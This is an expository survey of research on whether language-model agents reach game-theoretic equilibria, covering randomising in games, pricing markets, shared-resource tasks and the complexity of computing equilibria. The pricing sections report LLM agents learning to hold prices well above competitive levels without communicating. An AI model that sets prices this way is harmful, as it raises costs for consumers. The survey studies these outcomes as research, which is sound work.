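A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, which might suit it to games that require randomising. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this on six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The models played each round of Matching Pennies in a fresh conversation, and Foster repeated every version of the prompt 10 or 40 times.

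The prize for one kind of match varied. In equilibrium, a larger prize changes only Odd's strategy, and Even still chooses each action half the time, as in the earlier example where Even wins 7 for two heads. But when the models reasoned before answering and the prize was at its highest, those in Even's position chose the high-prize action 95 to 99.7 per cent of the time. Human subjects in an earlier study did so 96 per cent of the time.

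When the prizes gave Even no reason to prefer either action, the models almost always picked whichever the prompt listed first. Foster listed each action first equally often, so the overall split was close to half and half even though the models were hardly randomising. Foster also read 68 of the replies to the versions with larger prizes. In at least 48, the model worked out the correct mixture and then argued for a single action.

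In a separate task with no opponent, each model had to choose between two letters with given probabilities. When the probabilities were unequal, every model that reasoned before answering chose the more likely letter more than 98 per cent of the time. Showing the models their earlier choices made some models too regular. When told to choose each letter half the time, Gemma 4 chose each exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-choice sequences, so anyone who had seen nine choices could predict the tenth.

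A tool that supplies random numbers cut the models' average error on this second task from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less, about what chance alone would produce. In the game, however, some models rarely used the tool. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were balanced and in 7 per cent when they were not. Foster estimated that even with the tool available, an opponent who knew a model's habits could earn 4 to 14 per cent more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the gain was too small to detect. These figures measure distance from equilibrium directly, but they do not show whether repeated losses would correct the bias, because every decision was a single round.

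### Repeated games and regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) measured the regret of language-model agents in repeated games, including some with randomly generated payoffs. In a large share of cases, total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round fell, and equilibria emerged in the agents' long-run play. Low regret guarantees only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, and a finite experiment cannot show that regret would keep falling against every opponent.

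The form in which agents receive their history can affect whether they approach equilibrium. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), 18 agents repeatedly chose routes through a network. In one of the two networks tested, their distance from equilibrium fell steadily over the rounds when they received a summary of earlier rounds, but showed little or no trend when they received the full transcript. Telling agents their regret, meaning how much better they could have done with a different choice, also helped.

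*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which play must eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, a result that resembles Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. The conditions are roughly that each agent applies Thompson sampling to its opponent's strategy, and the paper argues that language models that reason can meet them. In its experiments, a model plays against itself in five repeated games, from the prisoner's dilemma to a contest over marketing promotions, so they don't show whether agents from different developers would have compatible beliefs.

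Results on famous games may also overstate what the models can do. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that an untrained model's apparent skill came partly from remembering which action goes with which named game. To rule out memory, the researchers trained models on newly generated payoff tables. One method rewarded a model for being hard to exploit and never showed it the equilibrium. Exploitability may be the better training signal because it changes smoothly as payoffs change, while the equilibrium can jump.

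### Agents that set prices

In the standard pricing game, firms set prices at the same time, and firms that charge less sell more. Competition keeps equilibrium prices low if the game is played once, but if it repeats indefinitely, much higher prices can also be an equilibrium because firms can punish anyone who undercuts. Agents that charge high prices are therefore away from the one-shot equilibrium, but they may still be at an equilibrium of the repeated game.

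In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that two programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much long-run profit each choice brings. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, put GPT-4 agents in the same two-firm market for 300 rounds. These agents also reached high prices, although their only instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

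Lee extended this market to four firms and used the cheapest models from four developers. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 rounds. The one-shot equilibrium price was 1.33 and the monopoly price, which maximises the firms' joint profit, was 2.05. In the table, 0 per cent means the equilibrium profit and 100 per cent the monopoly profit. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

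| Model used by all four firms | Profit | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

The GPT firms earned less than at equilibrium mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Two GPT firms were enough to keep a market from settling in most runs, since each combination of firms that included two of them settled in at most three of 20.

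Settled prices could be very far from the one-shot equilibrium. In four of the Gemini runs, all the firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 0.034 per round, and a firm that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.54. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave. Staying could make sense if rivals would retaliate against a price cut, but after round 30 Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22 per cent of the time, averaged over all markets. So at least some of these settled prices were probably not equilibria of the repeated game either.

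Researchers disagree about whether mixing different agents lowers prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that differences in patience do lower them, because an impatient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. Lee found no significant overall difference between markets with one model and markets with several. Profits in two-model markets tended to be higher than the average of the two models' single-model markets when one of the models was Gemini, which set the highest opening prices. They tended to be lower than that average when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT.

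Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, measured NashConv for seven conventional learning programs. Every pair, including each program against itself, competed for ten million rounds in a two-firm market where the cheaper firm makes all the sales. NashConv exceeded 5 per cent of the monopoly profit in only three of the 28 pairings, so these programs usually reached the one-shot equilibrium, though many took a long time. Pairs settled within 10,000 rounds when both programs calculated what every possible price would have earned. Pairs in which neither did so took a median of 600,000 rounds, which is 68 years at one price change an hour.

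Bichler and colleagues then put language-model agents in the same market. One version received the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every round. Two copies of it kept prices high over 300 rounds, leaving consumers with 15 per cent of the gains from trade. Another version received only a summary of its own results and chose a distribution of prices every 25 or 50 rounds. Two copies of it moved close to the one-shot equilibrium within 2,000 rounds, leaving consumers with 95 per cent. In a market with less similar products, either hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved how far prices rose above equilibrium.

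Some of these markets never settled. In one pairing, an agent kept returning to a high price while its rival sold just below it, and occasionally cut its own price to win customers back. With three agents that saw the full history, prices repeatedly collapsed and jumped back up, but with four such agents, all held the highest allowed price from round 74 onwards. Each result comes from a single 300-round run, so it is unclear how often these patterns occur.

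Bichler and colleagues do not call any of these patterns equilibria. That would have required replacing one agent's strategy with alternatives while its rivals kept responding as before, and they did not run this test. They also built a simple program that imitates the agents with summarised histories. Against some sequences of rival prices, the program's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the low regret researchers have measured in other games may not carry over to pricing.

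### Copies of one model choose alike

Many deployed agents run on the same few models. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of subjects open-ended prompts, such as "name a city", and rewarded them either for matching or for differing. They paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and compared the models with people.

| Reward for | Copies of one model agree | People agree |
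|---|---|---|
| Matching | 72% | 31% |
| Differing | 27% | 4% |

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced agreement in both cases, but people were still better than models at choosing different actions. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its reasoning but barely affected the results. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), 13 models playing one-shot games against their own copies also did well when the best outcome required matching actions and poorly when it required different ones.

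This wastes capacity when agents share a limited resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested 16 agents that each had one job and up to four rounds to get it processed by one of two simulated servers. In the main test, nine agents had one decision left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, and the agents had just seen evidence that A was working again after a failure. Agents running on four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, so about six jobs finished and B was barely used.

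That outcome is far from equilibrium. When all nine agents choose A, each has a two-thirds chance of success, but any one of them would be certain to succeed by switching alone to B. The agents did not know how many others were left, but when Ezaki and colleagues told Claude Haiku 5.5 the number, it still chose A every time.

The copies chose independently rather than coordinating. Ezaki and colleagues could closely predict the average number of completed jobs by assuming that each agent chose on its own with the same probabilities. Copies that receive the same prompt have the same strategy, which limits the equilibria they can reach. In the pure equilibria of this game, seven agents choose A, two choose B, and eight jobs finish, but identical agents can split this way only by chance. In the equilibrium where all nine use the same mixed strategy, each chooses A with probability 0.81, and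 7.29 jobs finish on average.

Giving each agent something that distinguishes it from the others can help. When each agent's prompt contained a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.00 completed jobs to 7.25. When all nine agents received the same number, the average fell to 5.12. The overall share of requests for A was almost the same in both cases, so the gain came from differences between agents within each group. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved, but Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A regardless of the numbers.

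A better model can become a disadvantage when too many agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran a pilot of the Minority Game, in which 11 agents repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent among ten weaker Gemini agents had a small, uncertain advantage. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the weaker ones. Giving agents private random numbers did not restore the advantage, because few of their choices followed the numbers.

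*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced conventional trading programs with language models in simulated financial markets and found that the models' actions became more correlated as their capability grew. When all the models relied on the same misleading information, prices were less stable than with traders who acted at random.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied tasks that look more like real deployments. In 77 scenarios, several users' requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Either one agent served all the users or each user had a separate agent. The study tested up to five models in each setting, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

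In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could message each other and 7 per cent when they could not. Larger teams were also more passive. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

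Separate agents did not always do worse than a single agent. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The single agent reached 84.3 per cent, but without the extra instructions. The teams needed a clear rule telling them to put urgent patients on the calendar that day instead of offering an alternative.

Paliskara and colleagues mainly scored how well the group did, which does not measure how far the agents were from equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The results are good evidence that separate agents often waste shared resources, but they do not show whether any one agent could have served its own user better if the others had behaved the same way.

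*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy for consumers and others sell for businesses. The buying agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying fast gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. The buyers' performance also fell sharply as the market grew. A buyer that accepts the first offer when a better one is available could gain by changing its strategy, so the agents were probably not playing an equilibrium, but the experiment did not test whether their play would converge.

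### Strong play without an equilibrium

Programs can play very well in games whose equilibria nobody can compute. Poker is the best-known example. In counterfactual regret minimisation, a method introduced in 2007, a program plays against itself and reduces its regret at each decision. Two-player poker is zero-sum, so the program's average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. According to *SpinGPT* (2025), a program called Cepheus had a nearly perfect equilibrium strategy for one two-player version by 2015.

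With six players, low regret no longer leads to a Nash equilibrium. Even a player who knew an exact equilibrium could lose by following it, because the other five might not play their equilibrium strategies. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built using self-play, still beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019, though one top professional finished about even. *Playing the Player* (2025) points out that Pluribus lost money overall before its results were statistically adjusted for luck. Its victory therefore depends on that adjustment, which is reasonable because luck can outweigh skill for thousands of hands.

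More recent programs have become strong through self-play in other games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a two-player strategy game in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These scores show that it is stronger than those players, but not how often an opponent designed to exploit it could win.

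*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that solves a simplified game before each move. In these simplified games, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, an opponent who knew the program's strategy could gain only 0.0004 on average. Because the simplification leaves out some options, the paper also reports a search for ways to beat the whole program, though such a search cannot prove that the program has no weaknesses. A second program, which did not aim for equilibrium, did equally well against a fixed set of opponents but could be exploited by an opponent that adapted to it.

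A program can beat particular opponents even when an equilibrium is hard to compute, because it only has to make fewer serious mistakes than they do.

### Changing players and unwritten payoffs

A textbook game has fixed players and payoffs, but a deployed agent's strategy depends on its prompt, including details that have nothing to do with the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had several models play games with the same rules and payoffs in different languages. Arabic prompts led to the highest share of agents that always defected, while English and Chinese prompts favoured repeating an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one.

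Updating an agent's model also changes the player. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and found that cooperation varied between developers and between generations of models. If play has settled among agents that run on the same model, an update can therefore replace many of the players at once. In the pricing experiment, each of the seven conventional programs kept one learning rule for ten million rounds, but commercial AI agents are unlikely to be that stable.

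The payoffs are also rarely written down. In the computing scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, users showed how important their jobs were only by describing deadlines and consequences. The researchers assigned numerical values to the jobs for scoring, but the agents never saw them. In a real deployment there may be no such numbers, and an analyst would have to guess how a user weighs money against time or one task against another. The same behaviour could count as an equilibrium under one guess and a mistake under another.

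The direct measurements of distance from equilibrium come from small games and simulated markets whose payoffs the researchers chose. None of these experiments tests whether agents that act for real users, with different prompts and models that change over time, converge to an equilibrium. There is not yet enough field data to find out. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but that pricing by language models is too recent for large-scale public data.

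## What an existence proof supports when predicting deployed agents

Nash's theorem alone does not justify predicting that a group of agents will play an equilibrium. The forecaster also has to believe that the agents will find one in time, and that it will be the one the forecaster computed. Nor does the theorem alone justify the assumption, which MIT News attributes to many economists, that a market's equilibrium may be hard to find but will accurately describe the market once someone has found it.

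### Jain's laptop and the market

The computer scientist Kamal Jain summed up the case against the first belief: "If your laptop can't find it, neither can the market." The blog post *The Tractability of Market Equilibria* (2009) quotes this remark and infers that most real markets are unstable, a stronger conclusion than the argument supports.

If the participants in a market quickly reached equilibrium by following rules that a computer can run, a computer could find the equilibrium by imitating them. It would be slower because the participants work in parallel, but a million participants do at most a million times as much work as one. A millionfold speedup offsets only about twenty doublings of the running time, and an exponential running time can double with every action added to the game. Papadimitriou made the same point to Communications of the ACM when he asked how a group of people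 could compute what the fastest computers cannot. According to a commentary in the same magazine, the hardness results apply even to algorithms that coordinate all the players centrally.

Economists often reply that "the players will eventually get there", as Biggar and colleagues put it. *The Complexity of Coordination* supports this reply with a simulation in which simple agents reached equilibrium within a reasonable time on a network where a few members have very many connections. This is evidence that equilibrium can be a good prediction for interactions like those in the simulation. It does not contradict Jain, because the computer that ran the simulation also found the equilibrium.

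The word "eventually" makes the reply harder to refute, because Jain's argument only rules out reaching equilibrium quickly. It is still an open question whether some easily computed rule always reaches equilibrium after exponentially many rounds. But a forecast about deployed agents covers a limited period. If developers replace the underlying model every six months, an equilibrium that play would have reached after ten years doesn't help predict how the agents will behave.

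A better objection to Jain is that the participants have information that the laptop lacks, such as their own costs and preferences, so a market might reach an equilibrium that no outsider has the data to compute. The participants would still have to reveal enough of this information to one another, and in some large games that takes exponentially many rounds.

### Random games and structured games

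Jain's argument applies only to games that are hard to solve, and the hardness theorem guarantees only that some such games exist. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) showed that two-player games with random payoffs are usually easy. If each player has n actions, the actions in a given cell of the payoff table are best responses to each other with probability 1/n². There are n² cells, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average. Many have none, but the expected number of equilibria in which each player mixes two actions rises with n, and large games almost always have at least one of these. An analyst can find one by testing every pair of actions for one player against every pair for the other. With 100 actions each, that is about 24.5 million cases, which a laptop can check quickly.

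"Almost always" is weaker than it sounds. For normally distributed payoffs, the bound on the chance of failure shrinks like 1/log n, so going from a hundred actions to a million only cuts the bound to a third. After a failure, the analyst has to use a general method such as Lemke–Howson, whose best known limit on running time is about 2.6ⁿ steps, or 10⁴¹ for 100 actions. A few failures could therefore make the average running time exponential. Whether any algorithm is fast on average for random games was still open in October 2025, when *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) settled most of a special case.

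Collevecchio and colleagues studied games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p is 1/2 and each player has 100 actions, the chance that no cell of the payoff table pays 1 to both players is 0.75¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁴⁹. Any cell that pays 1 to both is a pure equilibrium, so the algorithm almost never uses its slow fallback, which therefore has almost no effect on the average running time. For smaller values of p, the algorithm looks for equilibria that correspond to cycles in a graph of winning replies. They proved that this approach takes polynomial time on average for all but two narrow ranges of p.

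But random games may be a poor guide to real ones. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous range, a random game has no chance of being exactly zero-sum. In *Computing Equilibria*, Roughgarden (2009) notes that the same is true of many other kinds of game that people study, and prefers to ask which structures make a game easy to solve.

A game can have structure and still be hard to solve. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is easy if the players' payoffs in each cell add up to zero, or to the product of one number for the row and one for the column. If the payoffs add up to a sum of three such products, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard. Collevecchio and colleagues also list as hard the games in which each row and column has only a few nonzero payoffs. So the reply that real interactions have structure works only if the forecaster can name the structure and show that it makes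 an equilibrium easier to find.

### Adding noise to a hard game

Hard games might be rare coincidences that a small change in the payoffs would destroy. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to test such possibilities. It adds a little random noise to every number in the worst possible input and measures how long an algorithm takes on the result. In 2004 they used it to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, although it takes exponential time on specially built examples. With a little noise, its expected running time is polynomial.

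Many researchers expected small random changes to payoffs to make equilibria easy to find. Real payoffs always fluctuate a little, so agents might then never meet a hard game. But Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that noise is unlikely to help if it shrinks as fast as some inverse power of the number of actions. They conjectured that noise of a fixed size would make games easy. Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved that it does not, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD quickly.

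The proof protects a hard game from noise by replacing each action with a large block of copies that all have the same payoffs. Noise then changes each copy's payoff separately, but if the players spread their probabilities over many copies, the changes average out and the expected payoffs stay close to the original ones.

Players might instead concentrate on a few copies whose payoffs the noise raised. To prevent this, Boodaghians and colleagues added a random zero-sum game to the payoffs, in which a cell that is unusually good for one player is unusually bad for the other. At equilibrium, both players then have to spread their choices widely. The zero-sum payoffs therefore average out as well, and the equilibrium of the noisy game yields an approximate equilibrium of the original one.

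This result shows that noise alone does not make every game easy, but it is much weaker evidence about the games that agents actually play. With the block sizes in the proof, a hard game in which players have ten actions each becomes one in which they have 10¹⁰⁰ actions each. The theorem also concerns very accurate equilibria. If a forecaster accepts a fixed error, the sampling method takes only quasipolynomial time, with or without noise.

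An analyst can still use equilibrium analysis for two agents with a hundred actions each, because the Lemke–Howson algorithm will probably find an equilibrium. Computational hardness is a stronger objection to the claim that agents will find an equilibrium in any game, especially one with many agents.

### Which equilibrium?

If a game has several equilibria, computing one does not tell a forecaster which one the agents will play. Learning what the equilibria have in common, or whether any of them has a worrying property, could narrow the possibilities, but these questions are usually harder than finding a single equilibrium.

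Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which both players earn at least a given amount. Roughgarden gives a proof based on the problem of finding, say, 300 people in a network who are all friends with each other. In the game, each player names one person in the network and chooses to be nice or mean. Two nice players each earn 1 if they name two friends, 1 + 1/600 if they name the same person, and 0 if they name two strangers. If they name the same person and only one is mean, the mean player earns 300 and the nice one loses 300.

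A player who names any one person too often therefore invites a mean reply, so nice players must spread their choices over at least 300 people. Both players can earn an average of 1 + 1/180,000 only if these people are all friends with each other. An equilibrium with that payoff exists exactly when the network contains 300 people who are all friends with each other.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, built a game in which one equilibrium is obvious and a much better one may exist. The game uses n switches and a list of conditions on how to set them. Each of two players can either name a setting, such as "switch 1 on", or opt out. If both name settings that do not contradict each other, each earns 1. If only one opts out, that player earns 1 and the other loses 2. If both opt out, both earn 0, and neither can gain by changing alone, so this is always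 an equilibrium.

Instead of naming a setting, a player can name one of the conditions. This earns 2 against a setting that does nothing to meet the condition, and 2 − n against one that meets it. (Players can also name a switch, which has a similar effect and stops them from ignoring any switch.)

Suppose there are two switches and both must be on. If each player names "switch 1 on" or "switch 2 on" with equal probability, each earns 1. A player who instead names the condition "switch 1 must be on" earns 0 half the time and 2 half the time. That also averages 1, so the player gains nothing by deviating, and the game has a second equilibrium besides opting out. Adding the condition "switch 1 must be off" leaves opting out as the only equilibrium, because naming that condition earns 2 against either setting.

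When the game has hundreds of switches and a long list of conditions, deciding whether the better equilibrium exists is as hard as 3-SAT. An analyst who has found the equilibrium where everyone earns 0 cannot, in general, quickly find out whether there is another where the players earn the most they could. A game with 30 switches and no conditions gives each player only 91 actions but has over a billion equilibria.

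Conitzer and Sandholm used this construction to show that several other questions are NP-hard, including whether a game has more than one equilibrium and whether a player uses a particular action in any equilibrium. If that action is dangerous, such as a trading agent selling everything it owns, finding one equilibrium without it does not rule out others in which the agent takes it.

Roughgarden notes that Gilboa and Zemel's questions become easy for two players when asked about correlated equilibria instead, because a linear program can find the highest or lowest payoff. A forecaster can therefore calculate limits on what the agents will earn without knowing which equilibrium they will reach.

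### Bounds from low regret

Shapley's game, in which fictitious play can cycle forever, shows how much the forecast depends on the method. The row player earns 1 at Top–Left, Middle–Centre and Bottom–Right, and the column player earns 1 at Top–Right, Middle–Left and Bottom–Centre. All other payoffs are 0. The table gives forecasts of the players' combined payoff per round.

| Method | What the forecaster has to know | Total payoff |
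|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | The payoffs, and that the players reach equilibrium | 2/3 |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | The payoffs, and that regret is low | 2/3 to 1 |
| Sink equilibrium | How each player ranks the outcomes, and that play ends up in the sink | About 1 |
| Simulated fictitious play from Top–Left | The payoffs, the learning rule and the start | 1 |
| Simulated fictitious play from Top–Centre | The same | 0 |

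The range in the second row follows from the definition of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Let u₁ and u₂ be the players' average payoffs, and let q be the share of rounds in which the column player chooses Left. The row player would earn exactly q by always playing Top, so u₁ must be at least q. In the same way, always playing Middle or Bottom would earn the shares of Centre and Right. The three shares add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3, and u₁ is therefore at least 1/3. The same argument applied to the column player shows that u₂ is at least 1/3, so

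u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2/3.

The total cannot exceed 1 because no cell pays a total of more than 1. The Nash equilibrium, which is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, pays a total of 2/3. Choosing evenly among the six cells where someone wins pays a total of 1. This is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each player gets 1/2 and would earn only 1/3 from any fixed action. Mixing these two distributions gives every total in between, so narrowing the range requires knowing more about the players.

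A forecaster can use this range without knowing which learning rule the agents follow. If each player's regret is at most 0.05 per round, the lower limit falls only from 0.67 to 0.57. For example, after the 74 rounds of fictitious play starting at Top–Left, the row player has earned 46 and would have earned 49 by always playing Top. The column player has earned 28 and would have earned 32 by always playing Right. Both regrets are about 0.05 per round or less, and the players' combined payoff is exactly 1 per round.

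The range fails if regret stays high. When fictitious play starts at Top–Centre, the players switch actions at the same time and always earn 0, although either would earn about 1/3 by sticking to any one action. Among AI agents, the Gemini firms that never left their high opening price had even higher regret, since any of them could have earned many times as much by undercutting the others.

Regret is also hard to measure in a real deployment. Logs don't record what the agents' other options would have earned, so someone has to estimate it. Regret is also calculated with the other agents' actions held fixed, so an agent that keeps its price high because it expects retaliation may have high regret and still be behaving sensibly. These bounds can therefore miss the kind of collusion that a regulator would want to predict. For large groups, the linear program that gives the bounds becomes too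 big to write out.

### Where learning ends up

The idea of describing a game by where learning leads goes back to Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, who argued in 2019 that game theorists should stop treating failure to reach a Nash equilibrium as a defect of learning. A forecast of where learning leads gives a probability for each region that attracts play, so *Preference graphs* (2025) describes it as a solution to the equilibrium selection problem.

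Finding these regions directly is difficult, so Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested approximating them with sink equilibria. These are defined by arrows between cells of the payoff table, where an arrow leads from one cell to another whenever a single player can make that move without earning less. A sink equilibrium is a group of cells in which every cell can be reached from every other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out. Every game has at least one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, note that a computer can find them in time nearly linear in the size of the table. The forecaster needs to know only how each player ranks the outcomes, not how much better one outcome is than another.

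In Shapley's game, the six cells where someone wins form a cycle, and the players' payoffs in each sum to 1. But the column player earns 0 at Top–Left and would also earn 0 at Top–Centre. Such ties create arrows that lead out of the cycle, so the sink includes all nine cells. Shapley's original conditions exclude ties. Giving the loser in each of the six cells a payoff of 0.001 instead of 0 makes the cycle the only sink.

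Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, proved that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle of this kind attracts all nearby play under the replicator equation, whatever the exact payoffs. The cycle is also stable under best-response dynamics, a continuous-time relative of fictitious play. They give a polynomial-time test of stability for other repeating sequences of play. They also cite a family of three-player games, with the same preferences as Jordan's, in which the players can earn arbitrarily more on the cycle than at the Nash equilibrium.

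Sink equilibria are not always a reliable guide to where play ends up. Every region that attracts play under the replicator equation contains at least one sink equilibrium. Researchers had conjectured that each region contains exactly one, but the 2025 paper disproved this. The arrows show one player changing its action at a time, while players who learn by adjusting probabilities all change at once. These players can leave a sink through mixtures that the arrows do not show, so two separate sinks can belong to the same region.

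In *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) studied a broad family of no-regret rules that includes the replicator equation. They found a game with three players and two actions each in which no player gains by leaving a certain group of cells, yet play that starts close to the group drifts away. Whether play drifts away can depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Abbadi and colleagues point out that this matters to designers who turn a ranking of outcomes into numerical rewards for AI systems, since two sets of rewards with the same ranking can lead to very different behaviour.

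They also identified a case in which preferences are enough. Suppose the forecaster lists some actions for each player, and no player can do as well by using an action off its list while the others stay on theirs. The set of strategies that use only the listed actions then attracts all nearby play. The forecaster may be able to use this to rule out a dangerous action, but only for agents that learn by rules of this family and start close to that set.

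A sink can also be too large to be useful. In Matching Pennies it contains all four cells, so it excludes nothing.

### Estimating the game from simulations

All these methods need a payoff table, or at least a ranking of outcomes, and usually nobody has written one down for deployed agents. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the forecaster estimates the payoffs by picking a few candidate strategies, such as agents with a cautious or an aggressive prompt, and simulating every combination many times. The average results fill in a table, which the forecaster can analyse like any other payoff table.

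Treating agents as interchangeable keeps the payoff table manageable. Ten agents with five possible strategies have nearly ten million combinations if it matters who uses which strategy, but only 1,001 if only the number of agents using each strategy matters. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 2,400 runs per combination, or 2.4 million in all, are enough to estimate all the average payoffs to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. An equilibrium of the estimated table is then a 0.1-Nash equilibrium of the true game restricted to these five strategies.

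The biggest risk is leaving out a strategy that the agents will discover. If an analyst of Shapley's game considered only Top and Middle for the row player and Left and Centre for the column player, Top–Left would be a pure equilibrium, and the analyst might predict that the row player wins every round. But in the full game, the column player immediately switches to Right.

The analyst can reduce this risk by searching for a strategy that beats the predicted equilibrium, adding it to the table and repeating the process. But a failed search does not prove that no such strategy exists. The estimated game can also have several equilibria, so the analyst must still choose between them. The analyst can instead look for sink equilibria in the table, which researchers have used to rank game-playing algorithms.

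### Running the agents

The most direct way to forecast what agents will do is to run copies of them in a simulation of their environment. The forecaster doesn't have to assume low regret or convergence, but needs the agents' actual models, prompts and tools, a realistic simulation, and the order in which the agents act.

The result can depend heavily on where play starts, as the last two rows of the table show. In the version of the game where about a third of random starts led to equilibrium, *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* found that players who started exactly at the equilibrium, an even mixture, moved away and did not settle back on it, because fictitious play always picks a single action.

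A single run is therefore weak evidence, and the forecaster should vary the starting conditions and report how often each outcome occurs. Even many runs can miss a rare outcome. If prices never crash in 300 independent runs, the true chance of a crash in each run could still be about 1 per cent, which is high for a market that restarts every day.

Runs also have to be long enough. A 300-round test would have revealed little about the conventional pricing programs that settled only after hundreds of thousands of rounds. With language models, each round costs money and takes time, and a developer may change the model before a long simulation finishes. The forecaster can rerun the test after every update, but agents from other companies may change without notice, and their prompts are usually private.
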